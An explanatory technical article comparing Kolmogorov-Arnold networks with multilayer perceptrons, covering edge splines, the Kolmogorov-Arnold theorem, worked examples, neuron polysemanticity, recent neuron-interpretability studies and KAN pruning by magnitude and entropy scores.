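# Kolmogorov-Arnold networks and multilayer perceptrons: which has more inspectable units, and what interpretability is gained

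## What a Kolmogorov-Arnold network is

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) is a neural network in which every connection carries a learned function of one variable, which can be plotted as a curve. In the standard design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection carries a single number. Researchers often call KANs interpretable for this reason, which raises the questions of whether the curves are easier to examine than an MLP's numbers and how much examining them helps people understand the whole network.

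Both designs take in a list of numbers, pass it through layers of nodes and output one or more numbers. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. MLPs are the default choice for this kind of work. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, MLPs hold almost all the parameters outside the tables that represent words. KANs in their present form are much newer. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed them in *KAN*, an April 2024 paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

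### Two kinds of layer

A node in an MLP multiplies each incoming value by the number on its connection, adds up the products together with a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Write $x_{l,i}$ for the value at node $i$ of layer $l$. Node $j$ of the next layer then computes

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} w_{l,j,i}\,x_{l,i} + b_{l,j}\right)$$

Here $w_{l,j,i}$ is the weight on the connection, $b_{l,j}$ is a constant called the bias, and $n_l$ is the number of nodes in layer $l$. The function $\sigma$ is the same at every node. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Without $\sigma$, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The last layer usually omits $\sigma$.

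A KAN moves the nonlinear work onto the connections. Each one has its own learned function $\phi$, and the node only adds:

$$x_{l+1,j} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \phi_{l,j,i}(x_{l,i})$$

A connection is usually called an edge here, so $\phi_{l,j,i}$ is an edge function and its plot is an edge curve. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang et al., 2026) describes the difference between MLPs and KANs as one of order. An MLP combines its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the result, while a KAN applies a nonlinear function to each input separately and then combines the results.

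A list of layer widths gives the shape of either kind of network. Shape [2,5,1] means two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, with every node connected to every node of the next layer. That makes 2 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 15 connections. An MLP of this shape has 15 weights and up to six biases. A KAN has 15 curves, and its output written out in full is

$$f(x,y) = \sum_{q=1}^{5} \Phi_q\big(\phi_{q,1}(x) + \phi_{q,2}(y)\big)$$

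Without a hidden layer, a KAN of shape [2,1] computes only $\phi_1(x) + \phi_2(y)$. Statisticians call this an additive model, in which the effect of $x$ never depends on $y$. Inputs can interact only when a second layer of curves acts on sums from the first. This second layer makes a KAN more powerful than an additive model but also harder to read, because each of its curves takes as input a sum that may have no meaning outside the network.

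### What one edge function is made of

A computer cannot search over all possible curves. It needs a formula with a finite number of adjustable parts, and Liu and colleagues chose this one:

$$\phi(x) = w_b\,\mathrm{silu}(x) + w_s\,\mathrm{spline}(x), \qquad \mathrm{silu}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The SiLU term is a fixed, smooth curve, close to zero for large negative inputs and close to $x$ for large positive ones. The spline term, whose shape is learned, starts close to zero everywhere, so every edge begins as a scaled SiLU curve and changes shape during training.

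The spline is a sum of B-splines, small smooth humps at fixed positions along the input axis, each multiplied by a learned coefficient: $\mathrm{spline}(x) = \sum_i c_i B_i(x)$. The positions are set by a grid that divides the input range into $G$ equal intervals, where $G$ is called the grid size. Each hump consists of polynomial pieces of degree $k$. KANs normally use cubic pieces ($k = 3$), which join without any jump in slope or curvature. A cubic hump spans four neighbouring intervals, and it takes $G + k$ humps to fully cover the input range, including its two ends.

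For example, a grid of five intervals from −1 to 1, each 0.4 wide, has 5 + 3 = 8 humps. The input $x = 0.5$ falls in the fourth interval, where only the fourth to seventh humps are above zero. Their heights there are about 0.003, 0.315, 0.612 and 0.070, which add up to 1. The spline's value at 0.5 is therefore a weighted average of four coefficients, and the other four don't affect it. B-splines are useful in practice because changing one coefficient bends the curve only where its hump is above zero.

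An edge with these settings therefore has ten parameters: eight spline coefficients and the two scale factors $w_b$ and $w_s$. The spline's scale factor $w_s$ is redundant because it could be folded into the coefficients, but Liu and colleagues keep it to control the overall size of the curve. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) gives $G + k + 3$ parameters per connection, which comes to eleven, although the parts it lists seem to add up to ten. At ten per edge, the [2,5,1] KAN has 150 parameters on its 15 connections, where the MLP has 15.

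Grid size determines how much detail a curve can show. At grid size 2, each curve is built from five cubic humps and the SiLU term. As Alves and Vicente (2026) point out in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, every edge curve in such a network is a mixture of the same six shapes, so all the curves will look smooth and simple whatever the network has learned. A finer grid allows more wiggles, but not all of them are informative. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on 1,000 examples of a known function, refining the grids every 200 steps from 3 points up to 1,000. Each time, they fitted the new spline to the old one by least squares to preserve what the network had learned. The error on the training examples dropped after almost every refinement, but the error on fresh examples fell only until a grid size of about 50, then rose. They had expected the turn at roughly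 67, where the network has as many parameters as examples. Past the turn, the extra detail in the curves follows the particular training points and makes the fit to the underlying function worse.

Each grid covers a limited range, beyond which the humps die away and only the SiLU term remains. The values that reach an inner edge shift as training changes the layers before it, so the original implementation moves each grid during training to follow them.

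Noorizadegan and colleagues catalogue KANs whose edge functions use Chebyshev polynomials, Gaussian bumps, sines and cosines, wavelets and other families instead of B-splines. The layer formula is the same in all of them.

Some networks of each kind can also be converted exactly into the other. Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, shows that any MLP with one hidden layer is already a KAN. The edge functions in its first layer are straight lines whose slopes are the MLP's weights and whose constant terms add up to the bias at each hidden node. Those in the second layer are scaled copies of $\sigma$. In the other direction, Noorizadegan and colleagues report a theorem that a KAN $W$ nodes wide, with pure spline edges and no SiLU term, has an exact MLP counterpart of width $(G+2k+1)W^2$ and at most twice the depth. For a KAN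 five nodes wide with grid size 5 and cubic splines, that is an MLP 300 nodes wide. The conversions preserve the function but change the parts that compute it, so any advantage in interpretability has to come from how a KAN divides up the computation.

### The theorem behind the name

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked whether one can build every continuous function of three variables out of continuous functions of two. He expected the answer to be no. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold proved him wrong, and Kolmogorov's version went further than the question required: functions of one variable are enough, provided one may also add. For every continuous function $f$ of $n$ variables, each between 0 and 1, there are continuous one-variable functions $\phi_{q,p}$ and $\Phi_q$ that rebuild it in two steps. The inner functions $\phi_{q,p}$ turn the inputs into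 $2n+1$ sums, one for each $q$:

$$s_q = \phi_{q,1}(x_1) + \phi_{q,2}(x_2) + \cdots + \phi_{q,n}(x_n)$$

The outer functions $\Phi_q$ then turn those sums into the value of $f$:

$$f = \Phi_1(s_1) + \Phi_2(s_2) + \cdots + \Phi_{2n+1}(s_{2n+1})$$

Multiplication illustrates how this is possible. In the identity $xy = \tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, the right-hand side uses only squares, scalings and sums, and it is a KAN of shape [2,2,1]. The theorem extends this kind of rewriting to every continuous function of $n$ inputs, with the fixed shape $[n, 2n+1, 1]$, which is [2,5,1] for two inputs.

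The theorem's inner functions $\phi_{q,p}$ do not depend on $f$, which is a problem for anyone who wants to interpret them. The same set works for every continuous function of $n$ variables, and only the outer functions $\Phi_q$ are specific to $f$. The inner functions encode $n$ numbers as one while keeping different regions of the input space distinct, so studying their curves would reveal how the encoding works but nothing about $f$.

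The packing also requires very irregular curves. Kolmogorov's inner functions are continuous but have no slope at any point. Noorizadegan and colleagues report that Fridman later found inner functions of limited steepness, but that Vitushkin and Henkin proved no universal set of them can have continuous slopes throughout. Liu and colleagues say the functions may be "non-smooth and even fractal" and that a network may be unable to learn them in practice. Machine-learning researchers had largely dismissed the theorem for this reason. A few did build networks on it, including a 2003 model with cubic splines in both layers that Ismailov considers a close forerunner of the KAN. Most of that work kept to the theorem's two layers and its width of $2n+1$.

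Liu and colleagues gave up the exact theorem and kept its pattern. They noticed that the inner functions and the outer functions each form a layer of the same type, a grid of one-variable functions followed by sums, and that one can stack as many such layers as one likes, at any width. They also restricted the edge functions to smooth curves. Their bet is that the functions people meet in science are mostly smooth and built up from a few simple steps, so that a smooth network of modest size will often exist even though the theorem does not promise one. Extra depth can help. They give the example

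$$\exp\big(\sin(x_1^2+x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2+x_4^2)\big)$$

which a KAN of shape [4,2,1,1] expresses with smooth curves, while a version with only two layers of curves may have to be rough.

Their own approximation theorem assumes that the function has a smooth representation of this layered kind. Under that assumption, splines of degree $k$ on a grid of size $G$ can match the function with an error that shrinks like $G^{-(k+1)}$, or $G^{-4}$ for cubic splines. The theorem does not say which functions have such a representation or how to find it. Ismailov proves without this assumption that KANs with these spline edges can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, even with the degree and the grid fixed in advance, so long as the network may grow. MLPs have long had the same guarantee, and nobody takes it as a sign that they are readable. The Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem inspired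 the design of KANs, but it gives no reason to think that a trained KAN's curves will mean something.

### One forward pass by hand

Liu and colleagues use a small function as their running example:

$$f(x,y) = \exp\big(\sin(\pi x) + y^2\big)$$

A KAN of shape [2,1,1] can express $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$ exactly, with three edges. The edge from $x$ to the single hidden node carries $\sin(\pi x)$, and the edge from $y$ to that node carries $y^2$. The edge from the hidden node to the output carries the exponential function.

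When $x = 0.5$ and $y = 1$, the first edge gives $\sin(\pi/2) = 1$ and the second gives $1^2 = 1$. The hidden node adds them to get 2. The last edge turns this into $e^2 \approx 7.389$, which is the network's output because the output node has only one incoming edge.

A trained network would approximate each of the three functions with a spline plus a SiLU term. With both scale factors at 1, the SiLU term of the first edge contributes about 0.311 at $x = 0.5$, and the spline has to supply the remaining 0.689. The hidden value of 2 also shows why grids have to move. For inputs between −1 and 1, the sine lies between −1 and 1 and the square between 0 and 1, so the last edge receives values from −1 to 2. If its grid stopped at 1, only the SiLU term and the tails of the last few spline basis functions would cover the top third of that range.

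An MLP of shape [2,1,1] cannot compute this function. Its one hidden node receives only a weighted sum of $x$ and $y$, and no choice of weights turns that into a sine of one input plus the square of the other. A wider MLP can approximate the function as closely as needed, but it spreads the sine across many nodes, whereas the KAN represents it with a single curve. When Liu and colleagues started from a [2,5,1] KAN, removed the hidden nodes that did nothing and replaced the three remaining curves with named functions, they recovered the original formula.

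### Four claims inside one word

Examples like this one give KANs their reputation for interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of research on reverse-engineering neural networks, credits them with an "explicitly compositional and thus more interpretable structure", but notes that nobody has yet convincingly shown them working at the scale of large language models. The inference from "compositional" to "more interpretable" combines at least four different claims, and the three-edge network is small enough to examine each separately.

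The most modest claim is that a person can *inspect* the part, meaning isolate it and examine it exactly. This holds for the $y^2$ edge. One can compute its value at any input, plot it or delete it, without guessing what it computes. The same is true in larger KANs. Alves and Vicente call the edges of their language model exact, separable functions of a single number. An MLP's weight can be inspected in the same way, though there is much less to see.

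Understanding an edge's function is a further step. A trained edge may carry a curve most people recognise, such as a parabola, but it may just as well carry a lopsided bump with no familiar name, and its input may be a hidden sum that doesn't correspond to any measured quantity. Even when every edge is readable, the whole network may not be. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) proposes a score for how many of a network's active edges have a short formula, and warns that a network with a perfect score can still amount to a cumbersome expression once the formulas are substituted into each other. With three edges the substitution fits on one line, but each further layer adds another level of nesting.

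Even a curve that is both exact and familiar may fail to explain an output. At $x = 0.5$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 lifts the output of the example network from 2.718 to 7.389, a gain of 4.671. At $x = -0.5$, the same change in $y$, along the same parabola, lifts it from 0.368 to 1, a gain of 0.632. The parabola is correct in both cases, but it does not show how much $y$ matters, because that depends on what the rest of the network does with the sum. Mysore (2026), in *Temporal Functional Circuits*, makes this objection to KANs that predict time series: "visualizing learned splines is not the same as explaining forecasts". An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, which can be tested by changing the part it describes and measuring what happens to the output.

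The last claim, that no other part could have taken this one's place, is false even in this example. Doubling both curves in the first layer, to $2\sin(\pi x)$ and $2y^2$, and replacing $\exp(u)$ with $\exp(u/2)$ leaves every output the same. People tend to assume the claim without stating it, especially when they treat an edge curve as a discovery about the world. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, prove that this freedom of scale remains even if every curve is forced to average zero, and conclude that a KAN's overall fit can converge to the truth while its individual curves do not converge.

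Changing the scale of an edge function is fairly harmless, since a parabola remains a parabola, but other changes can alter its shape. The product $xy$ equals $\tfrac12(x+y)^2 - \tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ and also $\tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$. Both formulas are exact KANs of shape [2,2,1], but the first has parabolas on two of its four input edges, while the second has straight lines on all four. If two researchers trained this architecture on the same data and plotted the edge from $x$ to the second hidden node, one could find a parabola and the other a line, and both would be correct.

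## What can be inspected in each kind of network

The edges are the first place to look in a trained KAN. In an MLP, one can inspect the weight on each connection and each neuron, as a node together with its fixed nonlinear function is usually called.

| Unit | What a person sees | What is exact | What else one must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAN edge | A curve | The output for any incoming value | What the incoming value stands for, and what later edges do with the sum |
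| MLP weight | One number | The number | The neuron's other weights and its bias, and where its output goes |
| MLP neuron | One activation for each input to the network, and lists of weights in and out | The activation for any set of incoming values | What each incoming value stands for, and what later layers do with the output |

All three parts are exact, so exactness alone doesn't favour the KAN. An edge is easier to take in at once because it has one input, and a single plot shows everything it does over the range of its grid. A neuron with hundreds of inputs can't be plotted this way. Its nonlinear function $\sigma$ is the same as every other neuron's, so only its weights distinguish it. People therefore study a neuron by collecting inputs that produce a large activation and looking for what those inputs have in common. The resulting description is a guess from a sample, even though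 the activations are exact.

A single weight in a multilayer perceptron means very little on its own. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the function the network computes, so a weight of 3 is large or small only relative to the other weights. The edges of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network can be rescaled similarly, but a rescaled curve keeps its shape.

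A KAN edge has the greatest advantage over an MLP neuron in the first layer, where the horizontal axis of the edge's plot may be a temperature or a price. In deeper layers, the horizontal axis is a sum of earlier curves, which depends on all the network's inputs, just as a neuron's activation does. KANs also have far more edges than MLPs have neurons. The small language models that Alves and Vicente trained pass 384 numbers into each feed-forward block, the part of a transformer where the MLP normally sits. The MLP version has 1,536 neurons per block, while the KAN version has 384 × 384 = 147,456 edges, or 96 for every MLP neuron.

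### Why an MLP has no edge functions

One can get a curve out of an MLP by varying one input, holding the others still and plotting one output. Alves and Vicente do this for their MLP blocks, with the other inputs held at zero. For input $i$ and output $j$ the curve is

$$g_{j,i}(a) = \sum_h v_{j,h}\,\sigma(w_{h,i}\,a + b_h) + c_j$$

Here $a$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{h,i}$ is the weight from that input to neuron $h$, and $b_h$ is the neuron's bias. The weight from the neuron to output $j$ is $v_{j,h}$, and $c_j$ is the output's bias. When the other inputs are not zero, they add a term $r_h$ to each neuron's sum, which becomes $w_{h,i}\,a + b_h + r_h$. Because this term is inside $\sigma$, changing it can change the shape of the curve. In a KAN layer, the other inputs are added outside the edge function, so they shift the node's total without changing the shape of the edge curve.

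An MLP with inputs $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1 can compute $|x+y|$ by adding the activations of two ReLU neurons, one receiving $x + y$ and the other $-x - y$. With $y$ held at 0, the plot of the output against $x$ is a V with its point at zero. With $y$ at 1 it is a straight line rising from 0 to 2, and with $y$ at −1 it is a straight line falling from 2 to 0. So $x$ raises the output, lowers it or does both depending on the value of $y$, which a plot against $x$ alone doesn't show.

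Adding the curves together does not reproduce the network's output either. The two probes at zero are $|x|$ and $|y|$. At $x = 1$, $y = -1$, they sum to 2, but the network outputs 0. Averaging over realistic values of the other input can be worse. If $y$ is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the average curve for $x$ is a flat line at 1, as though $x$ had no effect. Alves and Vicente call the probe "not a faithful circuit representation" and use it only as a rough reference when they measure how nonlinear their KAN edges are.

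The probe becomes exact, apart from constants, if every neuron in an MLP block receives only one input. Such a block is an additive model, and so is a single KAN layer. A KAN layer has exact edge functions because its inputs interact only in later layers. With two layers, the effect of one input can again depend on the other. For example, a KAN of shape [2,1,1] can also compute $|x+y|$, using two straight lines followed by a V-shaped curve, and none of these three curves is "the effect of $x$ on the output".

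### Rewriting one network as the other

Ismailov's conversion of an MLP with one hidden layer into a KAN extends to any depth. Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos (2025), in *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks*, give explicit methods for converting ReLU networks to KANs whose edge curves consist of straight segments, and back. In the conversion from a ReLU network to a KAN, the first edges are straight lines and the later ones are scaled copies of the ReLU, as in Ismailov's version. Depth and width stay the same, and by their count the conversion adds four parameters per neuron.

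The other direction builds each edge curve out of ReLU neurons, one per straight segment. Suppose an edge function starts at zero, rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$, falls with slope −1 until $x = 2$ and then rises with slope 2. For inputs from 0 upwards it equals

$$\phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

Each neuron switches on at a breakpoint and changes the slope by the right amount. At $x = 3$ the three terms are 3, −4 and 3, which add up to 2, the correct value. The KAN's single zigzag is now split across three neurons with identical hinge-shaped responses, and a person would have to notice that they belong together.

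A KAN layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $n^2$ edges, so with $s$ segments per edge the MLP needs $n^2 s$ neurons. A KAN of shape [5,5,5] with three segments per edge becomes an MLP with two hidden layers of 75 neurons each. Schoots and colleagues report that the number of non-zero parameters does not rise, which is true if the sum at each KAN node remains a separate step. But their construction folds those sums into the next layer's weights, as an ordinary MLP requires, so every neuron in the second hidden layer receives values from 15 neurons in the first. Of the 5,625 weights between the two hidden layers, 1,125 can be non-zero, compared with 300 parameters in the whole KAN.

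General theory gives a similar result for smooth splines. In *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who proved the conversion theorem that Noorizadegan and colleagues report, find that the KAN's parameter count grows in proportion to the grid size $G$ and the MLP's in proportion to $G^2$. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) bounds the MLP's parameter count by a constant times the square of the KAN's. Wang and colleagues don't know whether a deeper MLP could need fewer parameters. Their result also needs an unusual MLP, because matching cubic splines exactly requires a cubed ReLU as the nonlinear function, and this still cannot reproduce the SiLU term in standard KAN edges.

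Schoots and colleagues suggest that people could train a ReLU network, which is easier, and then translate it into a KAN to "benefit from the enhanced interpretability". They would seem to gain little, because all the edges leaving a given hidden node in the translated network carry the same hinge at different scales, apart from an added constant. Plotting them shows nothing that the list of weights didn't already contain. If a KAN is easier to understand, that must be because training the network in this form produced a few informative curves, which translation can't supply afterwards. Once such curves exist, the KAN format does help the reader, because a sine on one edge is easier to recognise than the same sine spread over dozens of neurons.

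### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The usual objection to MLP neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds a causal condition, requiring that two distinct concepts each produce a large activation and that changing those activations affect the behaviour tied to both. The standard example is a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it when arguing that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

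Superposition, a proposed explanation, holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, with the directions nearly at right angles. A cruder version uses two neurons whose activations may be negative. The activations (1, 0) represent concept A, (−0.5, 0.87) represent B and (−0.5, −0.87) represent C, so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. The test for a concept multiplies the current activations by that concept's pair of numbers, adds the products and sets negative totals to zero. When only A is present, the tests for A, B and C give 1, 0 and 0. When A and B occur together, the tests for A and B each give only 0.5. The scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together, but the first neuron is involved in representing all three.

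Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network with two neurons represents two concepts as (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts, even though each concept could have had its own neuron. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't establish that the network had more concepts to represent than neurons.

Either way, researchers who believed that neurons were mixtures looked for better units by training a second model on the first. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder. It takes the list of activations $h$ at some point in the network, turns it into a longer list $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$ from that:

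$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + d$$

Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the constants $e$ and $d$ to bring $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero. Researchers hope each entry of $z$, called a feature, will match one concept. A transcoder has the same structure but predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so it can replace the block. nuppal (2026) uses transcoders this way in *Tracing Feature Circuits* to trace behaviour in the language model GPT-2.

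One attraction of KANs over these tools is that their edges are part of the network itself. An autoencoder's features belong to a second model that only approximates the first, so the explanation omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But an MLP's neurons are also part of the network, so the comparison between KANs and MLPs depends a good deal on whether neurons are as hard to interpret as researchers had assumed.

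### The case for neurons in 2026

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a language model's computation takes about as few MLP neurons as autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped establish the original case against neurons, published a broader challenge to it, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. Many current models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums after passing one of them through SiLU,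 so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that gradually extend their range during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. For image models, Cammarata attributes the mixing to architecture. When Cammarata trained a version of Inception v1 with modern improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

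A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only some of its MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the MLP neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and from the description alone, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, switching a neuron off and substituting activations simulated from its description reversed 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

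*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons output. In a transformer, every block adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. A neuron's share of that output is its activation times one fixed list of numbers, so researchers can study what a neuron adds as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs look unrelated and the automatic description of them does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap, who work at Anthropic, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

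That figure measures mixing in what neurons add, whereas the cat-and-car example concerns what activates them, so the figure contradicts the older findings less directly than it may seem to. The "John" neuron, for example, is mixed by one standard and clean by the other. Shone and Dunlap also report that changing a fact usually takes many neurons, though these neurons tend to represent related concepts.

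Even if most neurons are readable, there may be too many for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) examines whether the results depend on the prompts researchers study. This is a serious concern for neurons, whose descriptions come from samples of text, but not for edge curves, which are complete over their grids whatever text is collected.

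Neurons also have practical uses. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. I know of no comparable tests for KAN edges at this scale.

### Whether a KAN node can mix concepts

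A KAN node sums the outputs of its incoming edges, and nothing in the design prevents it from combining unrelated concepts. Suppose one incoming edge outputs 1 when the picture contains a cat's face and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for the front of a car. Each edge responds to a single concept, but the node's value is 1 in either case, so the edges that leave it cannot distinguish a cat from a car. One can list exactly how much each edge contributed to the sum, but one can do the same for the weighted sum inside an MLP neuron.

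In principle, a KAN node can hold an even denser mixture than a neuron, because the functions on its outgoing edges can be complicated. For example, a node could compute $x + 10y$, where $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers from 0 to 9, so that the value 37 stands for $x = 7$ and $y = 3$. One outgoing edge with a staircase-shaped function can recover $y$, and another with a sawtooth-shaped function can recover $x$. A single ReLU can't recover either. Kolmogorov's theorem relies on a far more intricate encoding of this kind. In practice, smooth splines on a coarse grid can't represent so many steps, which limits such encodings but doesn't stop a node from mixing unrelated features, such as cats and cars.

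No published study appears to have tested directly whether the nodes of trained KANs mix concepts. Alves and Vicente write that KANs expose edge functions "instead of hidden-unit polysemanticity". This is literally true of their language model, because each feed-forward block is a single KAN layer with no hidden nodes. The edges connect one set of 384 coordinates directly to another, so any mixing would have to appear in those coordinates.

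A KAN may be harder to interpret when it replaces the MLP in a transformer block. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects transformers to compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because the stream has more need of compression and partly because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If so, an MLP neuron can still isolate a concept, because its weighted sum can pick out any direction in the stream. A KAN edge receives only one coordinate of the stream, which may mix several concepts, and its curve would then be an exact function of that mixture. Training might respond by aligning concepts with coordinates so that one-variable curves can use them. To find out, researchers would have to collect the inputs that drive a coordinate or node to extreme values, check whether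 they have anything in common, and then change the value and measure which behaviours change with it.

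## Removing edges and nodes

A newly trained KAN usually has too many curves to read. The [2,5,1] network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$ starts with 15, although three are enough. Pruning deletes edges or nodes with low importance scores. Liu and colleagues train the network with a penalty that pushes most edges towards zero, then delete the nodes that score below a threshold.

### The original procedure

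The procedure measures each edge by its average magnitude, meaning the average absolute value of its output over $N$ examples:

$$|\phi|_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left|\phi(x^{(s)})\right|$$

Here $x^{(s)}$ is the value that reaches the edge on example $s$. Adding up the magnitudes of all the edges in a layer gives the layer's total, $|\Phi|_1$. Each edge has a share $p = |\phi|_1 / |\Phi|_1$ of that total, and the entropy of the layer measures how evenly the shares are spread:

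$$S(\Phi) = -\sum_{\text{edges}} p \log p$$

The entropy is zero if one edge has the whole total, and it is highest, at the logarithm of the number of edges, if all the shares are equal. Training then minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on both quantities, summed over the layers:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\mu_1\sum_l |\Phi_l|_1 + \mu_2\sum_l S(\Phi_l)\right)$$

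The number $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues usually set $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ to 1. According to the documentation of their first software release, *kan package*, the entropy weight defaults to 2 and $\lambda$ to 0, so a user who keeps the defaults trains without any penalty.

Penalizing the absolute size of the weights is a standard way to make an MLP sparse. Liu and colleagues found that the equivalent penalty for KANs left many duplicate functions, so they added a penalty on entropy. One hidden node can supply a curve of magnitude 1 to the output, or five identical nodes can each supply a fifth of it. The outgoing magnitudes add up to 1 either way, but the entropy is 0 with one node and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ with five. The duplicates also need incoming curves, but training can keep those small and make the outgoing curves steeper to compensate. The magnitude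 penalty is still needed because entropy depends only on each curve's share of the layer's total magnitude, so halving every curve leaves it unchanged.

Even with both terms, training tends to leave small curves rather than exact zeros, so the procedure needs a cutoff. It gives each hidden node an incoming score and an outgoing score, which are the largest magnitudes among the edges on either side. For node $j$ of layer $l$ they are

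$$\text{incoming}_{l,j} = \max_i |\phi_{l-1,j,i}|_1$$

$$\text{outgoing}_{l,j} = \max_k |\phi_{l,k,j}|_1$$

A node stays only if both its incoming and outgoing scores exceed a threshold, 0.01 by default. The paper prints $l+1$ in the outgoing score, apparently by mistake.

The automatic pruning in the first KAN release removed whole nodes, together with all their edges. An edge whose function was close to zero remained if the nodes at both its ends did. Users could delete a specific edge by hand from the start, using a separate command, but in that release the common claim that each function in a KAN can be removed separately was true only of manual deletion.

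The size of the pruned network also depends on chance, and Liu and colleagues report that some random starting points left it larger than necessary. Very coarse grids were also a problem, because the network then combined several inflexible curves where one flexible curve would have been enough.

### A worked example with a constant edge

The table gives the magnitude of each edge and the resulting scores for an invented KAN of shape [2,3,1], with inputs $x$ and $y$ and hidden nodes A, B and C.

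| Node | Edge from $x$ | Edge from $y$ | Edge to output | Incoming score | Outgoing score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 1.50 | Stays |
| B | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.30 | Goes |
| C | 0 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | Stays |

The six magnitudes in the first layer add up to 2, so the shares are 0.30, 0.20, 0.003, 0.002, 0 and 0.495. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.06. Since $e^{1.06} \approx 2.9$, the layer is about as concentrated as one with 2.9 equal edges. In the second layer the shares are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, and the entropy is about 0.73. With both weights at 1, the penalty is 2 + 2 + 1.06 + 0.73 = 5.79 before multiplying by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it adds about 0.058 to the training loss.

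Now suppose the edge from $y$ to C outputs 0.99 for every value of $y$. It has the largest magnitude in its layer but carries no information about $y$. Node C therefore always has the value 0.99, and its outgoing edge always produces the same number, say 0.20. C easily passes both tests, even though deleting it and adding 0.20 to the output would leave the function unchanged.

A diagram of the network would be misleading too. The software draws each edge with an opacity of $\tanh(3|\phi|_1)$, which is 0.995 here, so the useless edge is the darkest line in its layer. The documentation also describes a plotting mode that uses the standard deviation of the edge's output, and there the constant edge disappears because its output doesn't vary.

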